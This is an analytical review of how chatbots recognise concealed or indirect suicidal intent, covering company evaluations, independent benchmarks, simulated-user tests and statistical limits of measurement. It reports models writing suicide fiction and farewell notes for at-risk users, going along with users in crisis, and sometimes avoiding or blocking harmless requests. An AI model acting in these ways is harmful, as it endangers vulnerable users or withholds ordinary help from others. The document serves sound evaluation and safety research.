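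The model that writes the notes has to select what to record without seeing what the user will say later, so it may omit a series of hints that are each too weak to record. The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, the mistake would affect later conversations until the note expired.

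According to OpenAI, its May updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The second figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Both come from deliberately difficult internal tests that simulate high-risk situations. The notes summarising earlier conversations probably contributed little to the 50% gain, since those tests involved only a single conversation. OpenAI had also trained the model to make better use of context, which may explain that gain and part of the 39%.

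OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the percentages are relative increases in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 67% in the long conversations before the update, because a 50% increase from 67% already reaches 100%. By the same reasoning, it was at most 72% across conversations. The earlier system would then have failed in at least a third of the long-conversation cases and more than a quarter of the cross-conversation cases. The current failure rate could be anywhere from near zero to quite high, since a 50% increase could raise the share of safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

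Notes are most useful when warning signs are spread over separate conversations and at least one sign was clear enough to record. They can also help when a user becomes more guarded. If someone described a plan last week and now denies it, plays it down or asks about suicide for a story, the earlier statement can still inform the reply. But if the person was guarded from the start, there is nothing to record. The notes also don't include anything the person told a doctor, a friend or another company's chatbot.

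### Asking the user

Asking about suicidal thoughts can raise the share of suicidal users who disclose them. In the earlier example, raising that share increased overall sensitivity more than any other change.

Clinical guidance generally recommends asking about suicide directly and in plain words. The psychiatrist Shawn Christopher Shea developed an interview method, the Chronological Assessment of Suicide Events, for patients who are reluctant to talk. The clinician makes an admission easier, for instance by remarking that many people in similar pain think about suicide, and then goes through present, recent and past episodes. The clinician asks what the patient did or thought rather than how serious it was, because a patient can play down an opinion more easily than a sequence of events.

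Many people worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, in which classes were randomly assigned a survey with or without questions about suicide. In a second survey two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference easily explained by chance. Students with a previous suicide attempt appeared less suicidal if their first survey had included the questions. Mike Crawford and colleagues (2011) also found no sign of harm in a randomised trial with 443 general practice patients who had signs of depression. A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

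This evidence makes it unlikely that a chatbot's question would do harm by itself. But in the studies, the questions came from questionnaires, researchers and clinicians, and a chatbot might ask at a worse moment or respond badly to the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 asks users about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor and is better at distinguishing them from urges to self-harm without a wish to die. It also avoids promising that a call to a crisis line will never lead to contact with the emergency services. But it sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Fear of the consequences is a main reason people conceal suicidal thoughts, so such replies could make them less willing to confide in a human.

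People determined to hide suicidal intent can answer no when a chatbot asks about it. Suppose the signs in a conversation suggest a 20% chance that the user is suicidal. Suppose also that half of suicidal users deny it, as in Joseph Obegi's review, and that 2% of the others answer yes because they misunderstand or are joking. Among 100 such users, 10 of the 20 suicidal ones say yes, as do one or two of the other 80. A yes therefore raises the probability from 20% to about 86%, while a no lowers it only to about 11%.

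A system that treated the denial as conclusive would be wrong about one in nine such users. This figure depends on how honest people are with a chatbot. If 70% of suicidal users said yes when asked, the probability that a user who said no was suicidal would fall to about 7%, so a denial would be stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

The chatbot also has to choose whom to ask about suicide. A mental health app can ask every user, as Sona did in its trial, but this is impractical for a general chatbot, which many people use for unrelated tasks such as finding a recipe. A general chatbot is more likely to ask people who have already given some sign of risk, so it would never ask users who give none.

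### The companies' test results

Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from tests of their models' replies, mostly run with classifiers and other safeguards outside the model switched off. The scores measure whether a reply was acceptable, not whether the model recognised that the user was suicidal.

For its single-message tests, Anthropic wrote artificial messages of three kinds: clearly concerning, benign, and ambiguous, such as fiction, research or indirect expressions of distress. Its December 2025 announcement gives scores for the clearly concerning and benign messages but not for the ambiguous ones, which most resemble concealment. The company's multi-turn tests check, among other things, whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. By 2026 it was using simulated users for such tests. Policy experts specify a persona, its aims and its tactics,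 and another Claude model writes the user's messages. A conversation counts as a success only if every reply is appropriate.

| | Claude 4.5 models (2025), no system prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), no system prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), with claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate or harmless replies to risky single messages | 98.6–99.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0–0.075% | 0% | 0.45% |
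| Appropriate multi-turn conversations | 86% (Opus), 78% (Sonnet) | 60% | 94% |

Models now rarely fail on single messages with clear signs of risk. Conversations are harder, and the later score of 60% is lower than the earlier 86% and 78%. This may not mean that the models got worse, because Anthropic revises its tests between releases. But Anthropic did report some regressions on suicide and self-harm for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models before Fable 5.1, and largely fixed them by changing the system prompt. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, about what a test with only 50 or so independent conversations would produce.

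The gap between 60% and 94% is more informative because both results come from the same model. Written instructions account for much of the gap, and a company that builds a product on Claude without similar instructions may get a result closer to 60%.

In OpenAI's best-known evaluation, from October 2025, an automated grader found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm complied with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. When several clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians shared only a loose standard. The 91% score therefore shows close compliance with OpenAI's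 guidelines, but experts often disagree about whether such replies are desirable.

OpenAI describes its offline tests, which are deliberately hard, as close to a worst case. They typically use very long conversations that contain undesired replies from past models. The failure rates are useful for comparing models within one test, but they are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

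Later scores have not risen steadily. On difficult prompts about self-harm, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the three models released in July scores between 0.945 and 0.962, where 1 means that no reply broke the rules. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.987. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, reports a statistically significant drop in the self-harm score in conversations with adversarial simulated users, from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users, and said that it would investigate the discrepancy.

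Scores from different documents are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave the model a score of 0.913 for self-harm with simulated users in May, but the August document lists the original GPT-5.5 Instant at 0.839. OpenAI warns that its datasets and graders change over time. OpenAI also scores each reply in these tests, while Anthropic scores whole conversations. If errors occurred at random, a model with 95% acceptable replies would complete only about 60% of ten-reply conversations without an error.

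OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the test closest to the problem of concealment. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the whole conversation can make it clear. OpenAI ran the test with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations, and reports significant gains for the new model on every set of conversations. The test still depends on signs of risk appearing somewhere in the text.

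## How well models recognise indirect and disguised intent

Researchers outside the main AI companies have run their own tests, several of which involve users who never say outright that they are suicidal. Some people hint because they struggle to say more, and others disguise their intent on purpose. Both groups can use the same words, so a text-based test measures how well a model recognises suicidal intent in either case.

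A model can reply poorly because it misses a sign of suicidal intent, because it detects the sign but completes the user's task anyway (for instance, by polishing a farewell letter), or because it treats a harmless request as dangerous. Most published scores combine these three failures, although each needs a different remedy. Training a model to detect hints better does not help if it already detects them and completes the task anyway. Making a model more sensitive to risk reduces missed signs, but it also causes the model to flag more harmless requests, such as those from novelists.

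### Hints in a single message

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, used a language model to generate 1,308 texts whose writers sound suicidal without saying so. They started from thought patterns that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as all-or-nothing thinking or the link between oneself and death that the implicit association test measures, and combined these with a source of stress, such as unemployment, bullying or grief. Two annotators read every text, and the researchers kept only those that both thought contained suicidal ideation.

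Eight models replied to the texts, and GPT-4 graded the replies out of 100. A reply was suitable if it did not intensify negative feelings, went beyond general reassurance and encouraged the person to seek professional or social support. Replies that scored below 60 counted as harmful. Each model answered once with a neutral system prompt and once with a hint that the person had been expressing existential concerns and needed a careful response. The newest model, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025.

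| | Suitable replies, no hint | Suitable replies, with hint | Harmful replies, no hint | Harmful replies, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1% | 53.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 48.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 36.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
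| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Without the hint, four of the eight models gave a suitable reply about half the time or less. Scores were lowest for texts that had no identifiable problem (such as a lost job) behind them. An obvious problem may have made the task easier, because a model can offer sensible help with unemployment without detecting anything suicidal in the message.

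With the hint, the share of harmful replies fell for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies also fell for six of them, and for DeepSeek-R1 it almost halved. Li and colleagues conclude that models do better when warned, which fits the first result but not the second. If the models had failed only because they missed the sign, pointing to it should have raised the share of suitable replies. The hint may have been too vague, since the example in the paper mentions purpose, belonging and meaning, but not suicide.

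Despite its title, the study does not measure detection directly, because nobody asked the models whether the writer was suicidal. A model could pass without recognising any risk if it recommended therapy to anyone unhappy. It would fail if it recognised the risk but responded only with warmth. All 1,308 texts were also meant to express suicidal thoughts, so the study cannot measure how often models would raise a false alarm about people who are sad but not suicidal.

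Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND studied questions that are plainly about suicide but don't reveal why the user is asking. They put 30 such questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), the chatbots generally did well at the two extremes of a five-level risk scale. They did not clearly distinguish between the levels in between. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, the second-highest level, 78% of the time.

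These risk levels describe the questions, not the people asking them. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that 13 clinicians rated how likely it was that a direct answer could be used for self-harm. A person planning suicide can ask a low-risk question, such as one about national statistics, and a crime novelist can ask a high-risk one. The study therefore tests whether chatbots withhold dangerous information, which matters whether or not they recognise the person's state. Repeating the same 30 questions 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot answers them, but little about how it would answer others.

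*Introducing CARE* describes a small pilot by Rosebud, a company that makes an AI journaling app. The pilot used five scenarios, each run ten times per model. In one, the user disguises a request as research, and 81% of the models failed. The result does not show whether the models missed the disguise or suspected it and helped anyway, and one scenario cannot establish how models handle research as a disguise in general.

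### Recognition and action in short conversations

A conversation gives a model more evidence than a single message, but the model has to connect it. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues ran 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns with each of eight models. Half of the scripts were explicit and half implicit. The models averaged 2.89 safety interventions, such as suggesting professional help, per explicit conversation and 1.55 per implicit one, which is 46% fewer. The scripts were mainly about growing delusions, so the drop may differ for suicidal thoughts. Some drop may also be reasonable, because weaker evidence gives a model less reason to intervene.

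The most detailed evidence on what happens after a model recognises a crisis comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 have one user message and nearly all the others have three. The distress is only implied in 165 of the conversations. Each of 25 models replied to the fixed user messages in three separate runs. Three language models then checked the final reply by majority vote against a list of about ten criteria for each conversation. A model drafted most of these lists, and the clinicians rewrote nearly all the criteria and added more.

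The identification criteria cover whether a reply recognises the user's distress and its type. The median model met 82.5% of them and the best met 93.3%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2%, so it often replied as if the user had not disclosed a crisis.

The benchmark includes 26 conversations in a category called masked distress. Rein and colleagues list the three categories with the lowest average scores and the two with the highest, and masked distress is not among them. Its average must therefore lie between 68.5% and 74.8%, close to the average of about 71% for all conversations. Masked distress does not seem to have been unusually difficult for the models. But a real user who wants to hide distress may not leave the kind of clue that clinicians presumably include when they write such a conversation for a test, one that another clinician would notice. The score also covers the whole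 reply, including its tone and the help it offers.

Rein and colleagues conclude that models have more difficulty acting on distress than recognising it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every identification criterion, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a suitable crisis service. Their counts also allow a comparison with conversations where the model missed an identification criterion, which this percentage excludes. Both sets of criteria exist for 713 conversations, and 25 models answered each one three times, giving 53,475 scored conversations.

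| Result | Scored conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one identification criterion | 17,138 | 32% |
| Met all identification criteria, missed a resource criterion | 12,824 | 24% |
| Met all identification and resource criteria | 23,513 | 44% |

Incomplete recognition was therefore more common than complete recognition followed by incomplete action. The researchers examined 200 conversations with a missed resource. In 94.5% of them, the model still offered some route to human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or the emergency services. In 5.5%, it offered no route to human help at any point, which corresponds to roughly 1.3% of all scored conversations.

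The 32% may also include replies from models that had noticed the danger. Clinicians who graded a sample of replies agreed on only 75.1% of the identification criteria, the lowest agreement on any part of the test. They agreed more often when the distress was implied (79.3%) than when it was explicit (74.0%), so the user's subtlety does not explain the disagreement. Rein and colleagues attribute it to an unclear standard. Some clinicians may have wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it.

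In a further experiment, the researchers paired each failed reply with one that met the criterion and asked the model which was the better message to send. They also showed it the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. About 85% of the lost score came from cases where the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it the better message. Only about 4% came from cases where it could not tell the two apart. For identification criteria, the models explicitly defended the failed reply's omission in 34% of their explanations.

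So a reply that appears to miss a sign may sometimes reflect a preference for not naming it. Addressing that would require different training, or agreement among clinicians on what a good reply contains, rather than better detection. However, the experiment concerns how models compare finished replies, so it cannot show what they had detected about the user when they wrote the original ones. The models also tended to prefer their own replies, even when the alternative was about as long.

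The models scored about the same however urgent the danger was, averaging 70.5% for users thinking about harming themselves, 70.0% for those planning it and 71.9% for those already acting. The criteria may have been more demanding for more urgent conversations, so similar scores do not mean the replies were the same. Still, a system that reserves its strongest responses for severe cases needs to judge how severe the risk is as well as whether it is present, and neither this test nor RAND's offers much evidence that models do so reliably.

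### Signs that build up over longer conversations

Signs of risk have little chance to accumulate in conversations with only three user messages. In DistressBench, the average score was 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for the longer conversations. Rein and colleagues caution that this difference does not show performance declining from turn to turn, because the longer conversations may be harder or have stricter criteria. They tried to measure such a decline by asking clinicians to rate each reply separately, but gave up because the clinicians' ratings agreed little more than expected by chance.

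The Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models in May 2026 with methods designed by clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation. GeekWire reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of risk but less well with early, subtle ones, and that GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough. A test that checked only for harmful answers would miss GPT-5.2's weakness.

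Mpathic also tested conversations about eating disorders, and all the models did worse on these. Users often present an eating disorder as dieting, discipline or healthy living. As with fiction about suicide, the model has to recognise a dangerous version of something that is usually harmless, and the user may not be hiding anything on purpose.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. Simulated users with particular mental health problems talk to chatbots, and an automated judge scores the conversations on several kinds of risk. Clinicians took part in a separate study to validate the method. The risks tended to build up over several turns, so a test that stopped after the first reply would miss many of them.

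Models appear to do worse in much longer conversations, although the evidence comes from only one model. Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. The red-teamers marked at least one violation in 18 of the 20. The most common, in 15 conversations, was going along with the user during a crisis. The labels apply to whole conversations, so it is unclear when the model first failed. Because the red-teamers were trying to produce failures, 18 in 20 is not an estimate of how often failures occur among ordinary users.

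### Transluce's simulated crises

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, and was published on August 31, 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The conversations contain over a million messages in total, or about 20 each, counting both sides. That is long enough for a user to hint at their intent several times, but much shorter than the exchanges some people have with a chatbot over weeks.

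Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. It made them more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Because the same simulated user can talk to every model, differences between the models' results depend less on who uses each chatbot.

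Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other half, including writing fiction about suicide, are exploratory, and it is less clear whether they do harm.

Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models helped users connect with other people significantly more often than earlier models did. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction even when the details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide. In a few conversations, they also helped users prepare for death, for example with farewell notes to loved ones.

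It is not always clear whether the models missed the sign or noticed it and helped anyway. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, that models "aren't great at detecting that" and still help with the task, which suggests that they miss the signs. But the evaluation also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may advise the user to seek support and then supply the text that caused concern.

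When a reply contains both harmful content and advice to seek help, the model has probably detected some risk, unless it adds such advice to anything that mentions death. Better detection would then make little difference, because the model supplies the content regardless of what it detects. Axios describes such replies as an improvement because older models more often produced harmful content with no sign of concern. The advice may still help a user who is concealing intent, but the user can ignore it and use the farewell note the model wrote.

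The problem also occurs outside simulations. Schwettmann told Axios that during the research a friend had shared fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide. The fiction included predictions of how Schwettmann might react.

A model can do better without refusing all such fiction. In the earlier example, 15 of 315 users who wrote about suicide were presenting their own thoughts as fiction, and their texts looked like all the others. Suppose now that a detail, such as a character who shares the user's recent losses, appears in 60% of the disguised requests and 3% of the honest ones. Nine requests of each kind would then contain it, and the probability of disguised intent among those 18 users would be 50%, compared with about 5% for the whole group.

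A probability of 50% is a good reason to pause the story and ask how the user is. Only nine honest writers would be asked unnecessarily, and the other 291 would notice nothing. Six of the 15 disguised users would still go undetected because their stories lack the detail. These numbers are invented for illustration. For distress to be apparent in fiction, the detail has to be much more common among people at risk than among other writers, and the model has to compare it with the rest of the conversation instead of judging the story alone.

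OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most outside researchers test. Apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Fable 5.1 did much better with the system prompt from the company's website.

Both results may be right. Transluce reported a general finding across models and behaviours, while Anthropic tested one model and measured success differently. A system prompt could make a model ask better questions without stopping it from writing a story. Either way, the safeguards in a company's app are not a reliable reason to dismiss failures found through the developer interface.

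### Harmless requests treated as dangerous

There is much less evidence on whether models are too cautious. Transluce simulated users in crisis, and DistressBench uses conversations with people in distress, so their scores don't measure how often a model would wrongly suspect a novelist, a student or a worried friend of being suicidal. A model could improve its results on users in distress by treating every user as a possible suicide risk.

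Some results suggest that models are cautious in the wrong places. According to 404 Media, the chatbots in the RAND study gave direct answers to questions about methods of self-harm but hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help, which is nearly the reverse of what a suicidal person needs. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Claude models almost never refused benign single messages. But refusal rates do not include less visible forms of excessive caution, such as interrupting a story with a helpline number or questioning a student's motives.

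A filter outside the model can also react more often to distress than to suicide planning. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, accessed through their own gateway, returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations that showed escalating distress but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. They could not determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway, and people who use Claude's own app may never encounter it.

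Testing for excessive caution would require pairs of conversations in which users ask for much the same story. In one, the user has suicidal thoughts and leaves a clue, and in the other, the user is well and the clue is absent. A model that responds cautiously only in the first has detected the clue, while one that does so in both has reacted to the topic. The proportion of cautious responses in each group would give the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, and dividing the first by the second would give the likelihood ratio for disguised intent.

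### Newer models compared with older ones

Newer models have improved most clearly on plainly harmful behaviour. In Transluce's simulated conversations, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of cases, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36%, depending on the model. Endorsement of suicide has become very rare. Transluce could test GPT-4o and some other older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their apps. The apps may have had other safeguards, so users could have experienced a smaller or larger improvement.

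Models' willingness to help with fiction and farewell notes has proved more persistent. One likely reason is that the right behaviour is harder to define. Developers can train a model never to encourage suicide, because doing so is wrong for every user. But writing a sad story is right for most users and wrong for a few, so the model has to work out which kind of user it is talking to. Training against harmful output can therefore succeed completely without improving a model's ability to recognise disguised intent.

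Scores on DistressBench do not rise steadily between closely related versions either. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best result of all 25 models, at 88.4%, while the newer Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 (71.6% against 69.4%), but only because it returned fewer empty replies. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

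Differences in reply length complicate comparisons between models. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first but also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for the models as a group. Longer replies have more room to meet each criterion, and after a simple adjustment for length, it fell to seventh. Rein and colleagues note that the adjustment may overcorrect, because naming a crisis line or writing a safety plan takes words too. Still, a model can gain points by adding more support to every reply without getting better at noticing who needs it.

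## What test scores leave unmeasured

To measure sensitivity for concealed risk, researchers would need a group of people who are hiding suicidal thoughts and a count of those the system missed. Most published chatbot tests have neither, so a model could score close to 100% and still miss most users who conceal their intent.

### Who decides that a user is at risk

In most tests, the person who writes or reads a conversation labels the user as at risk or not, and nothing that happens later can correct the label. Li and colleagues relied on two annotators, and Transluce's simulated users count as suicidal because they are described that way.

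A later attempt or death would be a poor check on a label that describes a person's current thoughts. A separate report of what the person was thinking at the time, such as in a confidential questionnaire, is a better check.

Even on real conversations, test scores can overstate a classifier's sensitivity if clinicians label the conversations from the text alone. When a user hides suicidal thoughts completely, the clinician labels the conversation as harmless, and a classifier that doesn't flag it is scored as correct. Suppose that 60 of 100 suicidal users leave no sign in the text. Clinicians identify the other 40, and the classifier flags 38 of those and none of the 60. The measured sensitivity is 95%, but the true figure is 38%.

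### How well simulated users conceal

Simulated conversations usually include a clue to the user's suicidal intent, because without one a model could pass only by suspecting every user. They therefore test partial concealment but not cases where the user gives no clue.

Even partial concealment is hard to simulate. The mental health company Spring Health leads the development of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the test against human judgement, using ten user profiles written by clinicians. Each profile specified the user's level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and disclosure (low, moderate or high). Three language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

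Three clinicians separately rated whether the chatbot in each conversation detected potential risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of its role. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. A language model judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, and the four judges the researchers tried ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

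The clinicians still disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. When most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the automated judges missed it 15 to 23% of the time. The judges agreed less with the clinicians on users who disclosed less, although these groups were small.

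Overall, the results support using the judge in place of clinicians. But both read the same invented conversations, so their agreement cannot show whether either would recognise concealed risk in a real person.

The clinicians also rated the simulated users themselves, with mixed results. These figures leave out one clinician who had helped to write the profiles.

| Clinicians' view of the simulated users | Result |
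|---|---|
| Risk level matched the profile | 71.6% of 208 ratings |
| Disclosure level matched the profile | 36.5% of 178 ratings |
| Realism as a person with mental health concerns | Median 4 out of 5 |
| Realism of the way of communicating | Median 3 out of 5 |

With three levels of disclosure, random guessing would match the profile about a third of the time, so a 36.5% match rate is little better than chance. When the ratings differed, clinicians rated disclosure higher than intended about as often as lower. The test therefore didn't reliably produce the guarded users it was meant to include. Bentley and colleagues say this reduces confidence in the test, since risk is hardest to detect when users disclose little.

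In about a quarter of the risk ratings, clinicians rated the risk lower than the simulated user's profile specified. The language model may have portrayed concealment convincingly, or it may have failed to portray the specified risk. An interview might show whether a real person was hiding suicidal intent, but a simulated user has no state of mind to ask about beyond the profile and the text.

Realism is also hard to judge. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA-MH* that clinicians may be comparing the conversations with talk therapy, whereas people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

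### The May 2026 version of VERA-MH

Belli and colleagues describe a larger version of the test, from May 2026, with 100 profiles. Thirty have high suicide risk, thirty medium, thirty low, and ten have none, for comparison. They recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns for each profile. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They reported 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score, because they gave a separate percentage for each of the four possible ratings on each of the five safety dimensions. They warn against using the detection ratings alone to measure how accurately a chatbot detects risk.

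The scoring can also hide successful concealment. If the judge detects no suicide risk in a conversation, it marks the conversation as not relevant, and the percentages for the other ratings exclude it. Suppose 20 of the 90 at-risk users hide their thoughts so well that the judge detects no risk, and the chatbot responds well to 63 of the other 70. It would score 90%, although it responded well to only 70% of the users at risk. Similarly, when a chatbot detects possible risk but the user denies having suicidal thoughts, the rating for guiding the user to human care can also be marked not relevant.

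VERA-MH publishes the share of conversations that are not relevant, which offers a partial check. Only 10% of the profiles have no risk, so a share well above 10% would suggest that the score leaves out some at-risk users.

Single scores for products don't show such details. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, Spring Health's chief product officer, writes that the company's AI first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, and 82 after the company improved the support the AI gives users before handing them to a clinician. Mathew also writes that it outperformed general-purpose chatbots. Spring Health has an interest in this result, since it sells the product and helped design the test. The improvement came from changes to what happens after detection, so it isn't evidence that the system recognises more people at risk.

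### Scoring the reply instead of the recognition

Many other tests infer recognition from what the chatbot writes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) separately rates the chatbot's awareness of risk, but the judge bases that rating on whether the reply matches the seriousness of what the user disclosed. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (2026), the judge saw one reply at a time and checked it for a referral or a question about safety. This method suits a study of how persistently chatbots offer help, but it does not measure recognition.

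Scoring replies can also underestimate how often chatbots recognize risk. In the validation of VERA-MH, the main judge gave half of the 90 conversations its worst rating for confirming risk, because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Some of these chatbots may have noticed the danger without asking about it. The same uncertainty affects *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which reports a 52% failure rate in responding to indirect suicide risk among simulated adolescents.

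A chatbot can get a reassuring test result by avoiding the subject of suicide altogether. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the RAND test of 30 questions about suicide with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as high risk. But it also directly answered only about 5% of those rated as very low risk, while three GPT-5 models answered all of them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash could be avoiding questions indiscriminately.

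### Why small tests miss rare failures

In a paper first published in January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues argue that small sets of prompts with little variety can miss rare but serious failures. If a chatbot fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test with 30 independent conversations has a 97% chance of finding no failures. The test would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

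The researchers also repeated three other published tests. Every model scored close to 100% on two of them, so those two can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The third used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.4% for Ash to 44% for GPT-5.1. How safe a model appears therefore depends heavily on which small test is used.

Real conversations also contain language that a test's author might not think of. One Ash user explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, then used it in later messages. A separate classifier missed those messages, but the chat model understood them and offered crisis resources. Someone determined to hide suicidal thoughts might not explain their code.

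### Missed cases that nobody counts

Companies that run chatbots have real conversations to study, but reviewers mostly read the ones a classifier has flagged. Such reviews can measure the classifier's precision but not its recall (sensitivity).

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 80 of them, so its precision is 80%. If it missed 20 other cases, it found 80 of 100 and its recall is also 80%. If it missed 920, it found 80 of 1,000 and its recall is 8%. Reviewers see the same 100 conversations either way, so they cannot tell which is true by reviewing the flags more carefully.

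Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, including those the classifier had not flagged. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. Ash's chat model had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

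The classifier had detected another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged, but clinicians did not review them. Even if all 456 were true cases, the classifier would have caught 456 of the 536 cases in this group, or 85%.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, dividing the three conversations without crisis resources by all 800 that the judge flagged. However, clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 800. Dividing instead by the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed gives a failure rate of 3.75%. Neither figure includes cases that the judge also missed.

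### Random samples of conversations

The most direct way to find such cases is to have clinicians read randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a system flagged. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 600 of the 20,000 conversations. The clinicians found six cases, all of which the judge had flagged.

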